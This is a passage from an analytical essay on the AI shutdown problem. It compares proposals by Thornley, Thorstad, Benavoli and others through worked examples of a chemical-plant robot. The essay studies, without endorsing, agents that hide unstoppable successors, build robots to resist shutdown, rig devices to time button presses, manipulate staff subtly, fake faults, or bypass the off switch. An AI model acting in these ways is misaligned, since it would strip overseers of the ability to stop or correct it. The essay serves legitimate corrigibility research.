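The exchange rate determines the probability the robot in effect assigns to each length. Let r be the weight of a unit of utility after a press, relative to a unit without one. Securing the site is worth 9 + 8kr, and the robot does it when k is above 1/(8r). With r = 1, the robot acts as if presses came half the time. To make it act as if they came once in a hundred times, trainers would set r to 1/99, which gives the same threshold for k as q = 0.99 in the causal design. Blocking the button and inviting a press each still lose by 1 for every positive r, so a badly chosen k or r affects only how well the robot prepares.

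Equal scales can produce odd results when there are many possible lengths. Suppose people might press the button on any of 30 days, or never, and the robot can secure the site only on the first morning. Doing so lowers the value of its work by 1 if nobody ever presses the button, and improves the aftermath by 8k if somebody does, whatever the day. With equal scales, the improvement counts 30 times and the loss once, so the robot secures the site if k is above 1/240. If the designers then divide time into half-days, there are 60 possible times for a press, and the threshold falls to 1/480, although nothing about the plant has changed. Trainers would have to decide deliberately how to divide the weight among the lengths.

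With fixed scales, the robot also doesn't respond to warnings, as in the causal design. If the manager announces that the button will be pressed at noon, the sums stay the same, so a robot that was going to leave the tanks full still does. Thornley criticizes Armstrong's and Holtman's agents for making long-term investments even when shutdown will almost certainly come first. Trainers can keep a neutral agent from doing this by choosing scales that match how often shutdown usually comes early, but the agent still won't adjust on a day when early shutdown is more or less likely than usual.

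They could instead train the robot to dislike leaving full tanks after a warning. POST allows this because the preference is between same-length trajectories. But for a robot that would otherwise have kept working, a warning would now be bad news whether or not anyone then pressed the button, so the robot would have a reason to turn off its phone to avoid receiving one.

### Reckless agents and lasting harm

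An agent that ignores the probability of being shut down also ignores how its own behavior affects that probability. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent that cares only about its user's bank balance can work honestly for $1 or steal $2. Either way, it adds $100 more if it keeps running. The probability of early shutdown is 0.01 if it works honestly and 0.99 if it steals, so the user can expect about $100 from honest work and $3 from theft. But the neutral agent steals, because theft brings in more at each trajectory length: $2 against $1 if the agent is shut down early, and $102 against $101 if it keeps running.

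Thorstad compares this kind of reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes: whether or not you end up in jail, you will have more money if you don't pay, so you shouldn't pay. The argument ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Thorstad adds that neutral agents can miss out on unlimited gains. If an agent can press a button to extend a coin-collecting game, a standard agent will learn to press it for the extra coins, but a neutral agent will choose between the short and long games at random, however many coins the long one offers. The same applies to a neutral agent that needs three more hours to leave a site safe and could secure them with a small sacrifice.

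Thornley anticipates the comparison by discussing a similar case, in which someone demands $10 to protect your parked car. Refusing is a mistake because you would rather pay and have an intact windshield than keep the money and have a smashed one. A POST-agent has no such preference for a longer run, so it makes no mistake by its own standards. This defends the agent's rationality, but Thorstad's complaint is about its performance, and its users do prefer longer runs.

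Thornley makes three replies to the problem of recklessness. First, any agent that doesn't always do what people want will sometimes make choices they dislike. Second, the neutral agent at least lets them shut it down afterwards. Third, they can then retrain it to care about avoiding illegal actions. If retraining lowers the value of stealing at the first timestep from 2 to 0, honest work becomes better than stealing at either trajectory length.

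The second and third replies are most convincing when stopping the agent also limits the damage. They are less reassuring if it has already poisoned a river. In such cases, concern for the aftermath can help, because the agent counts the lasting harm before it acts. Suppose theft does lasting harm that lowers the value of the outcome by h whenever the agent is stopped. Stealing is then worth 2 − h or 102 − h, depending on the trajectory's length. If h is above 1, honest work is better at either length, so neutrality alone is enough to make the agent honest.

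The harm may instead last only if people stop the agent early, for instance because a longer run would give it time to repay the victim at no cost to its user. Stealing is then worth 2 − h after a short run and still 102 after a long one, so the choice depends on how the two lengths are weighted. If they count equally, the agent works honestly when h is above 2. Suppose instead that the trainers gave the short run 1/99 of the long run's weight, to match the one-in-a-hundred chance that an honest agent is stopped early. The agent then steals unless h is above 100. Theft would almost certainly get it stopped early and leave the harm in place, but the agent still weights the short run as if it had worked honestly.

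## When does influencing the shutdown improve the aftermath itself?

A neutral agent won't give anything up merely to change when it is shut down. But it may choose an act that changes the timing of shutdown because the act also achieves something it values. ReSIC, the premise that resisting shutdown is costly, is supposed to make such acts rare. Thornley describes situations in which the premise fails even for an agent that cares only about what it achieves before shutdown. If the agent also values the aftermath, the premise fails in additional, more serious situations.

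### A factory on top of the button

In Thornley's simplest case, an agent that cares only about paperclips builds a factory in the most convenient place for making them, which happens to be on top of the only button that shuts the agent down. The agent loses no paperclips by blocking the button, because all its resources go into production and any other site would be less convenient. So no option that leaves the button clear is better, and ReSIC is false. Thornley's 2024 post on the same proposal uses a lemonade stand instead of a factory.

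Thornley calls this resistance accidental, since the agent would leave the button alone if the button were anywhere else. People can guard against it by setting up several independent ways to stop the agent, because the agent is very unlikely to block them all by chance.

This remedy assumes that the link between the factory and the button is a coincidence. In an exchange collected in *All of EJT's Comments + Replies* (EJT is Thornley's username), Max Harms, who favors training agents to be corrigible in general, describes a link that isn't coincidental. He imagines a paperclip agent whose factories and spacecraft can withstand weapons. The agent built them that way because the best designs were robust, not because it expected an attack.

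Concern for the aftermath makes this kind of overlap more likely. If an agent values only the paperclips made before its shutdown, its factory only has to last until then. If it also values the paperclips made afterwards, it has a reason to build a factory that keeps running unattended. A factory that can survive storms, power cuts and years of neglect may also be hard for people to switch off. Extra buttons would still stop the agent, but they would not stop the factory unless somebody had connected them to it.

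### When survival is evidence of power

Thornley's other exception concerns what an agent would learn from still running. In the earlier paperclip example, an agent that resisted and kept running made two paperclips. Suppose it would take its survival as evidence that it is powerful, and so would expect to make ten.

| Option | If it runs for 1 timestep | If it runs for 2 timesteps | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
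| Allow | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 4 |
| Resist | 0 (probability 0.1) | 10 (probability 0.9) | 10 |

Allowing shutdown is better by 1 after a short run, and resisting is better by 7 after a long one. Neutrality doesn't settle the choice, and Neutrality+ with equal scales favors resisting. Thornley credits Christian Tarsney and Ryan Greenblatt with suggesting cases like this, and points out that such cases can arise even if the agent judges its actions purely by their effects. The agent only has to ask what would probably be true if it were still running.

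Thornley expects such cases to cause little trouble in practice. If the agent allows shutdown and people leave it running, that is also good news, because it suggests that they will let it pursue its goals. Agents will probably be less sure of people's cooperation than of their own power, so news about cooperation should usually matter more than news about power. If it raised the expected output of allowing shutdown from 3 to more than 10, allowing shutdown would be better at both lengths.

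Surviving after a feeble attempt at resistance would also be better evidence of the agent's power than surviving after a determined one. In Thornley's example, the agent expects 11 paperclips from a long run if it devotes few resources to resisting, and 10 if it devotes many. So the neutral agent picks the feeble attempt, which lowers the chance of an early shutdown only from 0.9 to 0.8999. As the agent becomes surer of its own abilities, this evidence matters less, but the resources used in resisting matter as much as before.

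People can also make resistance less attractive to the agent. They could train the agent to dislike resisting, and even a weak, inconsistent dislike would help. Or they could pledge to stop supporting or trading with any agent they catch resisting.

These replies work well when the agent gains nothing from its effort except good news, but they are weaker when the effort changes what happens after shutdown. For example, an agent that makes its factory more durable has no reason to make only a weak effort, and the benefit doesn't fade as the agent learns more about itself.

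Pledges also have a drawback if the agent cares about the aftermath. People could threaten to dismantle whatever a misbehaving agent leaves behind, which would matter to the agent however early they stopped it. But the threat would also give the agent a reason to hide what it had built from them.

### A successor that people would fight

Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised a case of this kind in a comment under Thornley's 2024 post. The agent obeys an early version of Neutrality, which Thornley then called Timestep Dominance, and cares about the total number of paperclips over all time. It can build a successor that pursues paperclips regardless of the consequences and has no shutdown button. It can do this openly, in whatever way is easiest, or put extra effort into hiding the project.

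If people find out, they will shut the agent down and find it easier to fight the successor. A neutral agent ignores being shut down earlier, but it still counts the damage to the successor.

The made-up totals below show how much depends on what the agent counts. A stop is early if it comes before the successor is ready and late if it comes after. Hiding the project uses resources worth one paperclip.

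| What the agent counts | Open, early stop | Open, late stop | Hidden, early stop | Hidden, late stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips made before its own shutdown | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| All paperclips ever made | 1 | 10 | 0 | 100 |

If only output before shutdown counts, open building is better whether the stop comes early or late, and Neutrality rules out hiding. If the whole future counts, hiding is worse by 1 after an early stop and better by 90 after a late one. Neutrality then no longer decides between the two, and Neutrality+ with equal scales favors hiding by 100 to 11. To reverse this by adjusting the scales, trainers would have to give a late stop less than 1/90 of the weight of an early one.

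So the agent hides the project even though it isn't trying to avoid shutdown, and people are just as unable to respond in time as they would be if it were.

Greenblatt thinks the example also shows a wider weakness. Suppose people would stop the agent 999 times out of 1,000 if it built the successor openly. An ordinary agent would give little weight to the remaining case, but the neutral agent gives it full weight. Its behavior therefore depends heavily on what it expects in a bizarre situation where people see it doing something egregious and leave it running. Greenblatt offered the example as a worst-case counterexample and acknowledged that its exact assumptions might be unrealistic.

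### Would people fight the project and leave the agent running?

Thornley replied that if the agent builds openly and nobody stops it, people are probably more cooperative than the agent had thought and may also leave the successor alone. In the example, this could raise the value of open building after a late stop from 10 to 101. Open building would then be better than hiding at both lengths, so Neutrality would again rule out hiding. Greenblatt answered that it is very unclear why people would have failed to stop the agent in such an unlikely case. They might approve of the project, or they might have tried to stop it and failed.

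Thornley later gave a fuller version of the reply, after another commenter described an agent that builds a drone to remove a person from the site of a planned paperclip factory. Thornley accepted that a neutral agent would start building the drone if that had the highest expected value with the probabilities of the lengths held fixed. But Thornley thinks the downside is small if the agent builds cheaply and in the open, because people can notice and shut it down. Hiding would help the agent only if people who discovered the project would fight the project without shutting the agent down. Thornley finds this implausible, because shutting down an agent that doesn't resist shutdown is the obvious response.

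This reply is good as long as stopping the agent also ends the project. But a project can continue after the agent is stopped, and an agent that values the aftermath will take that into account. Suppose the successor is already running when the early stop comes. If the agent built it openly, people know about it and shut it down too, so the total is 1 paperclip. If the agent hid it, people stop only the agent, and the successor goes on to make 50 paperclips. After a late stop, the total is 10 if the agent built the successor openly and 99 if the agent hid it.

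Hiding is now better at both lengths, 50 against 1 and 99 against 10. Neutrality alone therefore requires the agent to hide the project, whatever scales are chosen.

The problem remains even if people who leave the agent running always leave its project alone too. Open building is then worth 100 after a late stop, 1 more than hiding, which uses up some resources. After an early stop, open building is still worth only 1, while hiding is worth 50. With equal scales, hiding wins by 149 to 101. Its advantage now comes from cases in which people shut the agent down early, which is the response Thornley expects.

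Greenblatt considered a repair in which people commit to a small probability of leaving the agent running and letting it do whatever it wants. If the agent built openly and was still running afterward, the most likely explanation would be that people were keeping this commitment, so building openly would look attractive. Greenblatt doubted that the repair was worthwhile, because if people could coordinate that precisely and make an AI care about such rare cases, there would be simpler ways to make it safe. The repair also doesn't help with a project that outlives the agent, because it affects only what happens when people don't stop the agent early.

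Harms questions whether an agent would act covertly mainly to avoid shutdown. EJT had argued that subtle manipulation is a form of resistance to shutdown, because the agent accepts a loss to make a longer run more likely. A neutral agent should therefore manipulate people crudely enough that they would notice, if it manipulates them at all. Harms replied that a person trying to gain control of a company doesn't plan around the risk of being killed, but would probably still settle on a subtle, patient and manipulative strategy. Subtlety can be worth the trouble simply because it works better. For an agent that values the aftermath, this advantage can extend past shutdown, because people may keep following a plan if they don't realize that the agent talked them into it.

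### Stopping the agent and stopping what it started

The agent in the last version of the example shuts down as soon as the signal arrives, and it would not have given up a single paperclip to delay the signal. By the definition used here, it is neutral about shutdown. But if people pressed the button because of what the agent was building, shutting it down has not stopped the thing that worried them.

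The difference is easy to miss because several authors deliberately set it aside. Thornley notes that corrigibility, as Soares and colleagues define it, requires an agent to keep cooperating as it creates new agents and modifies itself, but focuses on the narrower goal of making the agent itself stoppable. Thorstad likewise lists preserving people's ability to shut a system down "as the system evolves" among the original requirements, then sets it aside. This is a reasonable way to divide up the work, but an agent can meet the narrower goal perfectly while its successors defeat the purpose of the shutdown button.

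Thornley points out that an agent's copies would also be neutral, so they would let people stop them. But people can do this only if they know the copies exist and have a signal that reaches them. The copies' neutrality therefore keeps them from resisting shutdown, but it doesn't help if nobody is looking for them. If a neutral original values what its copies do after its shutdown, it has no reason to connect them to its own button.

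Harms also doubts that a neutral copy would always be the easiest helper to build. A simple agent that maximizes money might be easier, so a neutral agent might well build that instead unless somebody told it not to. Thornley answers that building a capable successor that isn't a copy would probably require training, which would leave the agent with an alignment problem of its own. People could also watch for that kind of training more easily than for every possible form of resistance.

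Harms suggested a more favorable view of the proposal. If people notice something wrong and shut everything down, the original agent will be off too, and it doesn't care what happens afterwards. It therefore lacks the usual reason to want unstoppable successors, and has no reason to object if people tell it to build only stoppable ones. EJT called this a good summary and agreed that truly corrigible agents have an advantage over agents that merely allow shutdown.

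If an agent values what its successor earns after the agent's own shutdown, a stoppable successor is worth less to it than an unstoppable one, even if people stop the original early. The agent may still obey an instruction to make its successor stoppable, but only if it values obedience more than the earnings it would lose.

One possible repair would be to use Carey and Everitt's definition of shutdown, so that a trajectory lasts until the agent's successors have stopped too. If people stopped the original on Monday and its successor on Friday, the trajectory would be as long as one in which both ran until Friday. The agent would then be neutral about how long its successors ran. Hiding a successor mainly to keep it running longer would violate Neutrality, because the agent would be making a sacrifice only to change the trajectory's length.

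However, the repair makes it harder to leave things in good order. Under the new measure, the robot on the building site has no preference between leaving behind a pump agent that stops when the trench is dry and one that stops an hour too soon. The measure also covers only agents. A factory run by fixed machinery that makes no decisions would still count as part of the aftermath, and the robot could still gain by making the factory hard to switch off.

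### Choosing which news brings a shutdown

An agent can also arrange to be shut down more often after some kinds of news than others. Under utility indifference, an agent has reason to build a mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button after a bad coin toss. Thornley shows that neutral agents also manage the news.

In Thornley's example, a money-making agent earns $1 at each of the first two timesteps. What happens next depends on a coin toss. If the coin lands on the bad side, the agent earns nothing at the third timestep, and people shut it down at the fourth. If the coin lands on the good side, people will probably shut the agent down at the third timestep, but if they don't, it earns another $3 before they shut it down at the fourth. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the coin lands on the good side.

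| Option | Bad side, stopped at 4, total $2 | Good side, stopped at 3, total $2 | Good side, stopped at 4, total $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't interfere | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Build the robot | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If the shutdown comes at the third timestep, the agent has $2 with or without the robot. If it comes at the fourth, the agent has an average of (0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 5) / 0.6 = $2.50 without the robot and (0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 5) / 0.9 = $3.33 with it. The average rises because the robot increases the probability of ending with $5 at the fourth timestep from 0.1 to 0.4. Since building the robot is no worse for the earlier shutdown and better for the later one, Neutrality requires the agent to build it.

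Thornley points out that the agent must act before it sees the coin. Once the coin has landed on the good side, the agent has no mixture of good and bad cases left to rearrange. If resisting would then lower its earnings by $1 at each length, it allows shutdown. So to manage the news, the agent must commit itself, or something it controls, to doing what it won't want to do later.

The agent could do this by changing its own preferences instead of building a robot. Neutral agents violate a standard condition called independence, which requires a preference between two prospects to stay the same when each is mixed in the same way with a third. Before the toss, the agent would like its later self to resist shutdown after good news, but afterwards it prefers not to. Thornley accepts that this gives the agent a motive to change its preferences, but expects such changes to be difficult, to take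 resources and usually to be visible.

If the robot itself costs $1 at the first timestep, the agent doesn't build it. The averages fall to $1 and $2.33, compared with $2 and $2.50 for leaving things alone. With equal scales, any cost above about $0.42 deters the agent. A robot that costs $0.20 would still be worth building, so people would have to keep such commitments expensive.

Thornley adds that an agent that does build a robot will build it in the cheapest way, which will probably be in the open. Suppose the agent has to choose between a hidden robot that costs $1 and carries a 1 percent risk of immediate shutdown, and an open one that costs $0.50 and carries a 99 percent risk. The neutral agent chooses the open one, because it is cheaper if the agent keeps running and no worse if the agent is shut down.

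This example assumes that people who don't shut the agent down at once also leave the robot in place. They might instead remove the robot and let the agent carry on, as an employer might take down an unauthorized camera without firing the person who installed it. An open robot would then achieve nothing, but a hidden one costing $0.20 would give averages that add up to $4.93, compared with $4.50 for not interfering, so the agent would hide the robot if it could do so that cheaply. Thornley's reply about successors sets aside this kind of case as implausible, but it seems more likely for a small device than for a rogue successor.

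If commitments are easy to make and the easiest way to make them happens to be hidden, Thornley expects a fairly harmless result. The agent will probably arrange to shut down immediately unless it gets the very best news. A trajectory that ends before the agent has done anything is worth 0 whatever the news, so the agent can shut down immediately in its bad cases without lowering any average. Once the aftermath counts, shutting down while the site is in a bad state lowers the average for immediate shutdown.

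### When the coin decides the aftermath

A different coin toss shows the effect of valuing the aftermath. Suppose the coin decides what state the site will be in if people stop the agent. The agent values the aftermath at 10 if the coin lands on the good side and 0 if it lands on the bad side, and it values continued work at 5 either way. If the agent doesn't interfere, the chance that people press the button is 0.5 whichever way the coin lands.

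Before the toss, the agent can install a device that raises the chance of a press to 0.9 on the good side and lowers it to 0.1 on the bad side. The overall chance of a press is still 0.5, so anyone who only counted presses would notice nothing unusual. But on the bad side, people now stop the agent only one time in ten, instead of half the time.

Without the device, an agent that follows Neutrality+ with equal scales values the pressed cases at 5 and the unpressed cases at 5, for a sum of 10. With the device, nine-tenths of presses come on the good side, so the pressed cases are worth 9 and the sum is 14. Neutrality would require the device even without the sum, because the device is better at one length and no worse at the other. If the aftermath had no value, both sums would be 5, and the agent would have no reason to install the device.

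The other designs respond differently:

| Design | Value without the device | Value with the device |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 5 | 7 |
| Utility indifference | 5 | 5 |
| Causal design, q = 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Neutrality+, equal scales | 10 | 14 |

An agent with utility indifference gains nothing from installing the device, because the correction cancels the value of the aftermath. Only the average value of continued work remains, and that is 5 with or without the device. An agent with the causal design also gains nothing, because under do(pressed) the press comes from outside and carries no information about the coin. The aftermath is therefore worth 10 half the time, whatever the agent has installed.

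The device does some good. It improves the ordinary agent's average outcome from 5 to 7, because the agent stops more often when the site is ready and keeps working more often when it isn't. A good foreman might want the same improvement, but would ask for more time instead of tampering with the button.

The neutral agent would also install a device that makes the average outcome worse. Suppose a tank is leaking on the bad side and further work spreads the leak, so continuing is worth −3 and stopping is still worth 0. On the good side, continuing is worth 5 and stopping 10, as before. By the agent's own values, stopping is better on both sides. A second device leaves the chance of a press at 0.5 on the good side but lowers it to 0.1 on the bad side.

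Without this device, the pressed cases average 5 and the unpressed cases average 1, for a sum of 6. With it, most of the remaining presses happen in the good case, so the pressed average rises to 8.33, while the unpressed average falls to −0.14. The sum rises to 8.19, so the neutral agent installs the device. But the true average outcome falls from 3 to 2.4, because the agent now usually keeps working while the tank leaks. An ordinary agent would refuse the device, and so would an agent with utility indifference, which considers only the unpressed average. The causal design scores 3 either way, so even a small penalty for installing the device would lead it to refuse.

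Thornley's point about losses still applies, since the neutral agent turns this device down if it lowers the value of the outcome by more than about 1.1 at each length. Increasing that loss won't deter the agent if the device is also useful to the site. For example, the agent might need to install a valve controller anyway, and the controller might happen to delay the stop signal during a leak.

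## Which kinds of concern for the aftermath leave the button alone?

An agent has little reason to hide a successor unless it values what the successor does after the agent itself has stopped. Most of the danger from a stopped chemical plant arises within days. Designers might therefore have a robot at such a plant care about those first few days and value nothing that happens later, so that it still has a reason to leave the plant safe but less reason to hide a successor.

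### Caring only about the first few days

Suppose the plant robot values the state of the site only when it stops and for three days afterwards. It still has a reason to drain the tanks, because full tanks are dangerous from the first day. But it gains much less from a successor. Suppose a hidden successor would produce 1 unit of value a day for 50 days, people would switch off an unhidden one at once, and hiding it uses up 1 unit. A robot with unlimited concern would gain 49 units by hiding the successor, while a robot with the three-day limit would gain 2.

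To remove the gain completely, the limit would have to be less than a day. But if draining the tanks takes two days, a robot that cares about only the first half day after shutdown has little reason to finish the job. The limit has to cover the slowest necessary cleanup and still be too short for a successor to make up for what the robot loses by hiding it, and no limit in this plant does both.

A time limit also gives the robot a reason to postpone harm. Suppose one tank is corroded and would start leaking the day after the stop. A proper repair lowers the value of continued work by 1. A plug lowers it by only 0.2 and holds for a week. But pressure builds up behind the plug, and when it fails, the leak does 10 units of damage. For the first three days the site looks the same either way, so the robot fits the plug.

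Designers could instead let the concern fade, so that each day counts for a fixed fraction of the day before. If the fraction is one half, the leak on the seventh day counts as only 0.08, and the robot still fits the plug. If the button is as likely to be pressed as not, the robot does the repair once the fraction reaches about 0.7. A successor that ran forever would then be worth 3.3 units, a modest temptation. But poison that takes 30 years to reach the groundwater would count for almost nothing.

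The limit can create a reason to be stopped. Suppose an ordinary robot has secured the site and gives the site and the work equal weight. It then learns that a tank will burst in ten days and do 10 units of damage whatever anyone does. Continued work is now worth 9 − 10 = −1. If the robot also counted the burst after a stop, stopping would be worth 8 − 10 = −2, and it would slightly prefer to continue. But the three-day limit leaves the burst out of the value of stopping today, which is therefore 8, so the robot has a strong reason to get the button pressed.

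So a time limit doesn't make an agent neutral, and designers would still need to combine it with a design that does. It also doesn't stop an agent from managing the news when a coin decides the site's state at the moment of the stop, because that moment counts however short the limit is.

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* proposes a related limit, that the agent should shut down gracefully and quickly, without influencing the world much. The paper acknowledges that such conditions are hard to specify, and suggests also arranging the agent's surroundings so that the quick way to stop is the easy one. At a chemical plant where a graceful stop takes two days, the agent can't stop both gracefully and quickly.

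### Ranking the instruction above everything else

Benavoli and colleagues don't weigh the instruction to stop against outcomes. In their game, every act has two parts: whether the robot ends up on or off, and what it does about its task. A person has already commanded the robot to shut down or stay on. The robot can leave things as they are, choose BLOCK, which keeps it on, or choose CAUSE, which turns it off.

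Under their independence condition, the robot's preferences about being off and about its tasks don't depend on each other. A standard theorem then implies that its utility is the sum of two numbers, one for being on or off and one for the task.

The value a robot places on being off has to depend on whether it has been told to shut down. Among tasks of equal value, it must value being off more than being on if it is never to block a requested shutdown, but less if it is never to cause an unrequested one.

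Benavoli and colleagues think a robot would have trouble learning this from examples of people's preferences. If the examples leave out the command, the robot learns to prefer whichever state, on or off, people chose more often, and then tries to bring that state about. If the examples include the command but there are too few of them, the robot may obey for some tasks and not for others. Benavoli and colleagues therefore suggest building in the dependence on the command and letting the robot learn only the values of tasks.

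Since no fixed bonus for obedience is always big enough, designers might try an infinite one, but that would make the robot useless. Infinity plus 8 equals infinity plus 0, so the robot could no longer tell a good way of obeying from a bad one. The solution is to keep two separate scores. For a plant robot that has been told to stop, they might look like this:

| What the robot does | Obedience | Everything else |
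|---|---|---|
| Stops with the tanks drained | 1 | 8 |
| Stops with the tanks full | 1 | 0 |
| Carries on and finishes the plant | 0 | 10 |
| Carries on and finishes a million plants | 0 | 10,000,000 |

The robot compares obedience first and uses the other score only to break ties, just as a dictionary puts "azure" before "bad" by comparing only their first letters. Mathematicians call such a ranking non-Archimedean because no number of finished plants adds up to one act of obedience, whereas enough copies of any positive ordinary number will exceed any larger one.

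This leaves room for concern about the aftermath in the second column. The plant robot breaks the independence condition, but that does no harm here because the first column alone rules out blocking or causing shutdown. Designers could therefore let the second column depend on whether the robot is on or off.

A problem arises when obedience is uncertain, because the first score then becomes a probability, and any difference in it, however small, outweighs everything in the second column. If the cable that carries the stop signal fails one time in a million, halving that risk takes precedence over draining the tanks. The robot would keep adding safeguards for the cable and might never start work on the site.

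The AI in *Stop button*, which watches people for signs that they want it shut down, has a similar problem. Someone on their way to the button might trip and die, so the AI would press it for them. The post doesn't treat this as a terrible problem, but an agent with strict priorities would monitor people without limit. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* raises the same kind of worry about an AI whose primary goal is to be off. Such an AI might first release other powerful AI systems to make sure it had succeeded, or delay shutting down while it rearranged the world to favor its plan.

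Strict priority could also give the robot a preference about which command it receives. Suppose it shuts down 9,999 times out of 10,000 when told to, but stays on only 999 times out of 1,000 when told to, because of power cuts. It then expects to obey more reliably if people tell it to stop, and would sacrifice the whole plant and the whole site to get that command. This can't happen in the game because the command is fixed before the robot acts. Benavoli and colleagues say they leave out time, and note that an agent might accept a loss now to manipulate the button later.

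They recognize a version of the problem in the rule "do not kill". Driving always carries some chance of killing someone, so a robot that put this rule strictly first might refuse to drive out for coffee. They consider shutdown easier because the instruction is clear and people can model its consequences. A clear instruction helps the robot know what counts as obeying, but tiny differences in the chance of obeying would still decide what it does.

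Designers could apply the priority only to what the robot chooses after it receives an instruction, not to how likely it is to end up obeying. The robot would then have no special reason to guard the cable or seek an easier command. But it would also have no special reason to keep the button working, which was a problem with the veto design too.

### Treating a press as information

A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's veto design proposed that an AI treat its button as a sensor. A robot that mines diamonds shouldn't tamper with its camera to show a diamond, because it is supposed to value diamonds, not pictures of them. For the same reason, an AI that values being stopped when something is wrong should have no reason to want the button pressed when nothing is wrong.

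In the commenter's simplest version, the AI values a whole sequence of events: people find a fault in it and tell it to shut down, it does so, they repair or replace it, and they end up with a better AI. What matters afterward is the repaired agent, and shutdown is only a means to that. According to the commenter, the shutdown problem looks so hard because people have tried to make shutdown valuable in itself.

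*The Off-Switch Game* calculates how much a robot gains from the information in a human's decision to press the off switch. The robot tries to maximize what is good for the human but doesn't know exactly what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. Suppose the plant robot thinks there is a 0.8 chance that further work is worth 10 to people and a 0.2 chance that it is worth −20, because of fumes it can't assess. Working without asking is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, and switching off is worth 0. If the human always decides correctly, asking is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the human stops the robot in exactly the bad cases. The robot would therefore give up as much as 4 to keep the button working. The paper's first theorem shows more generally that, with a perfectly rational human, the robot never loses by asking and so has no reason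 to switch itself off. It strictly gains by asking if it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

In the game, being off is worth 0. To add an aftermath, suppose that stopping with full tanks is worth −6 to people, and that securing the site first lowers the value of good work from 10 to 9 but raises the value of stopping to 0. Asking without securing the site is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 6 = 6.8, while securing it and then asking is worth 0.8 × 9 = 7.2. The robot therefore secures the site and leaves the decision about stopping to people. Nobody has to choose a weight k, because the robot is trying to use the weight that people themselves give to the site.

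This is the most attractive result so far, but it depends on how the robot compares its own judgment with the human's. If the human decides wrongly with probability e, whether or not there are fumes, asking in the version without an aftermath is worth 8 − 12e, and the robot stops asking once e exceeds one third. If the robot is more confident and puts the chance of fumes at only 0.01, working without asking is worth 9.7 and asking is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so the robot bypasses the button if the human's error rate is above 2 percent.

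*The Off-Switch Game* gives a general formula for a robot whose belief about the value of the action follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C)

Δ is what the robot gains by leaving the decision to the human. E[π′] measures how much the human's willingness to let the robot act increases as the action gets better, and P(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if presses came at random. The robot gains by deferring only if the first term is larger, which requires the robot to be truly uncertain and the human to have some judgment. The robot can also be right to ignore the human. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

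In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, so designers can't simply make it as unsure as possible. Extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

Benavoli and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases in which a robot inferred what a person valued from 30 noisy choices, to test the effect of ignoring uncertainty. A robot that kept only its best estimate never deferred to the person, but robots that also tracked their uncertainty deferred in some cases. Benavoli and colleagues also found that a perfectly rational person can look irrational if forced to choose between options they can't compare, because their answers vary from one occasion to the next. The robot then has less reason to trust their decisions. The researchers therefore want people to be able to answer that they can't say, as they may well need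 to when asked whether a drained tank is worth more than a finished roof.

The robot may also be wrong about what it needs to learn. In Carey's game, the system with a sign error is unsure about one feature of the human's values, but its faulty reward function favors continuing whatever that feature turns out to be. The human's instruction to stop therefore can't change its decision, and adding a button doesn't reduce the loss unless the programmers hard-code the system to obey. Carey concludes that a system would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which isn't practical. A button is meant to work when other assurances have failed, but this one depends on one of those assurances. A commenter on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* made a similar argument against relying on an AI trained to do what people mean. If the training fails, the AI will probably ignore the command to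 shut down too.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives two further reasons why an AI might not defer. It might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain that it would learn what people prefer. *The Off-Switch Game* concedes that a robot with sources of information besides the human might disable its switch, consult them, and then decide for itself whether to stop. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on how accurate the robot's confidence is and where else it can get information. At the chemical plant, a robot with its own gas sensors might well think it has better evidence than the staff do.

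An agent can also cause button presses that carry no information. Suppose the staff upgrade the plant robot whenever they stop it. The upgrade raises the value of its future work from 10 to 12, and each stoppage subtracts 0.5. A robot that values ending up repaired gains 1.5 from a false alarm. Requiring a genuine fault doesn't prevent this, because the robot could create one. People would then find the fault, stop the robot and repair it, completing every step in the commenter's sequence.

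The fact that nobody has pressed the button can also stop being evidence that nothing is wrong. Another reader of *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* imagined people training a superhuman AI programmer by checking its code for security holes. Once the AI can tell which holes they miss, the training rewards code that only looks secure, and nobody objects because nobody sees the remaining holes.

### Letting the agent seek its own shutdown

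All of the designs so far treat causing a press as a failure, which can seem perverse when stopping is the best thing to do. Suppose the plant robot has set off a reaction that it can't control and that further work would feed. We would want it to tell the staff to press the button at once, but a strict rule against causing its own shutdown would prevent it from doing so.

Thorstad drops the rule for this reason. An agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe must still shut down when asked and must not try to prevent the request, but it may encourage one.

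The dog that drops its find when told to has what Thorstad calls a conditional preference. Thorstad builds such preferences into Thornley's model by adding a step in which people may ask the agent to shut down before it decides what to do about the button. Because the request is a warning, many agents that would have resisted shutdown will now seek it. Benavoli and colleagues take a different approach but reach the same structure, in which the robot's preference for being off has to depend on what people have told it.

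A conditional preference for shutting down when asked governs only what the agent does after the request. The agent can still have a reason to avoid being asked, just as a dog that drops food on command has a reason to eat it behind the sofa, where nobody will give the command. Thorstad keeps the ban on preventing requests, which is needed to rule out this kind of evasion.

Soares and colleagues warned that an agent that wants the button pressed and can't press it itself may do harm to get someone else to press it. This is the objection to lifting the ban on causing shutdowns. Thorstad's restriction to catastrophic circumstances doesn't fully answer it, because the agent has to act on its own estimate of the circumstances. If the agent wrongly believes that carrying on would be disastrous, and the staff don't believe its warnings, it may think starting a small fire is justified to make them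 press the button.

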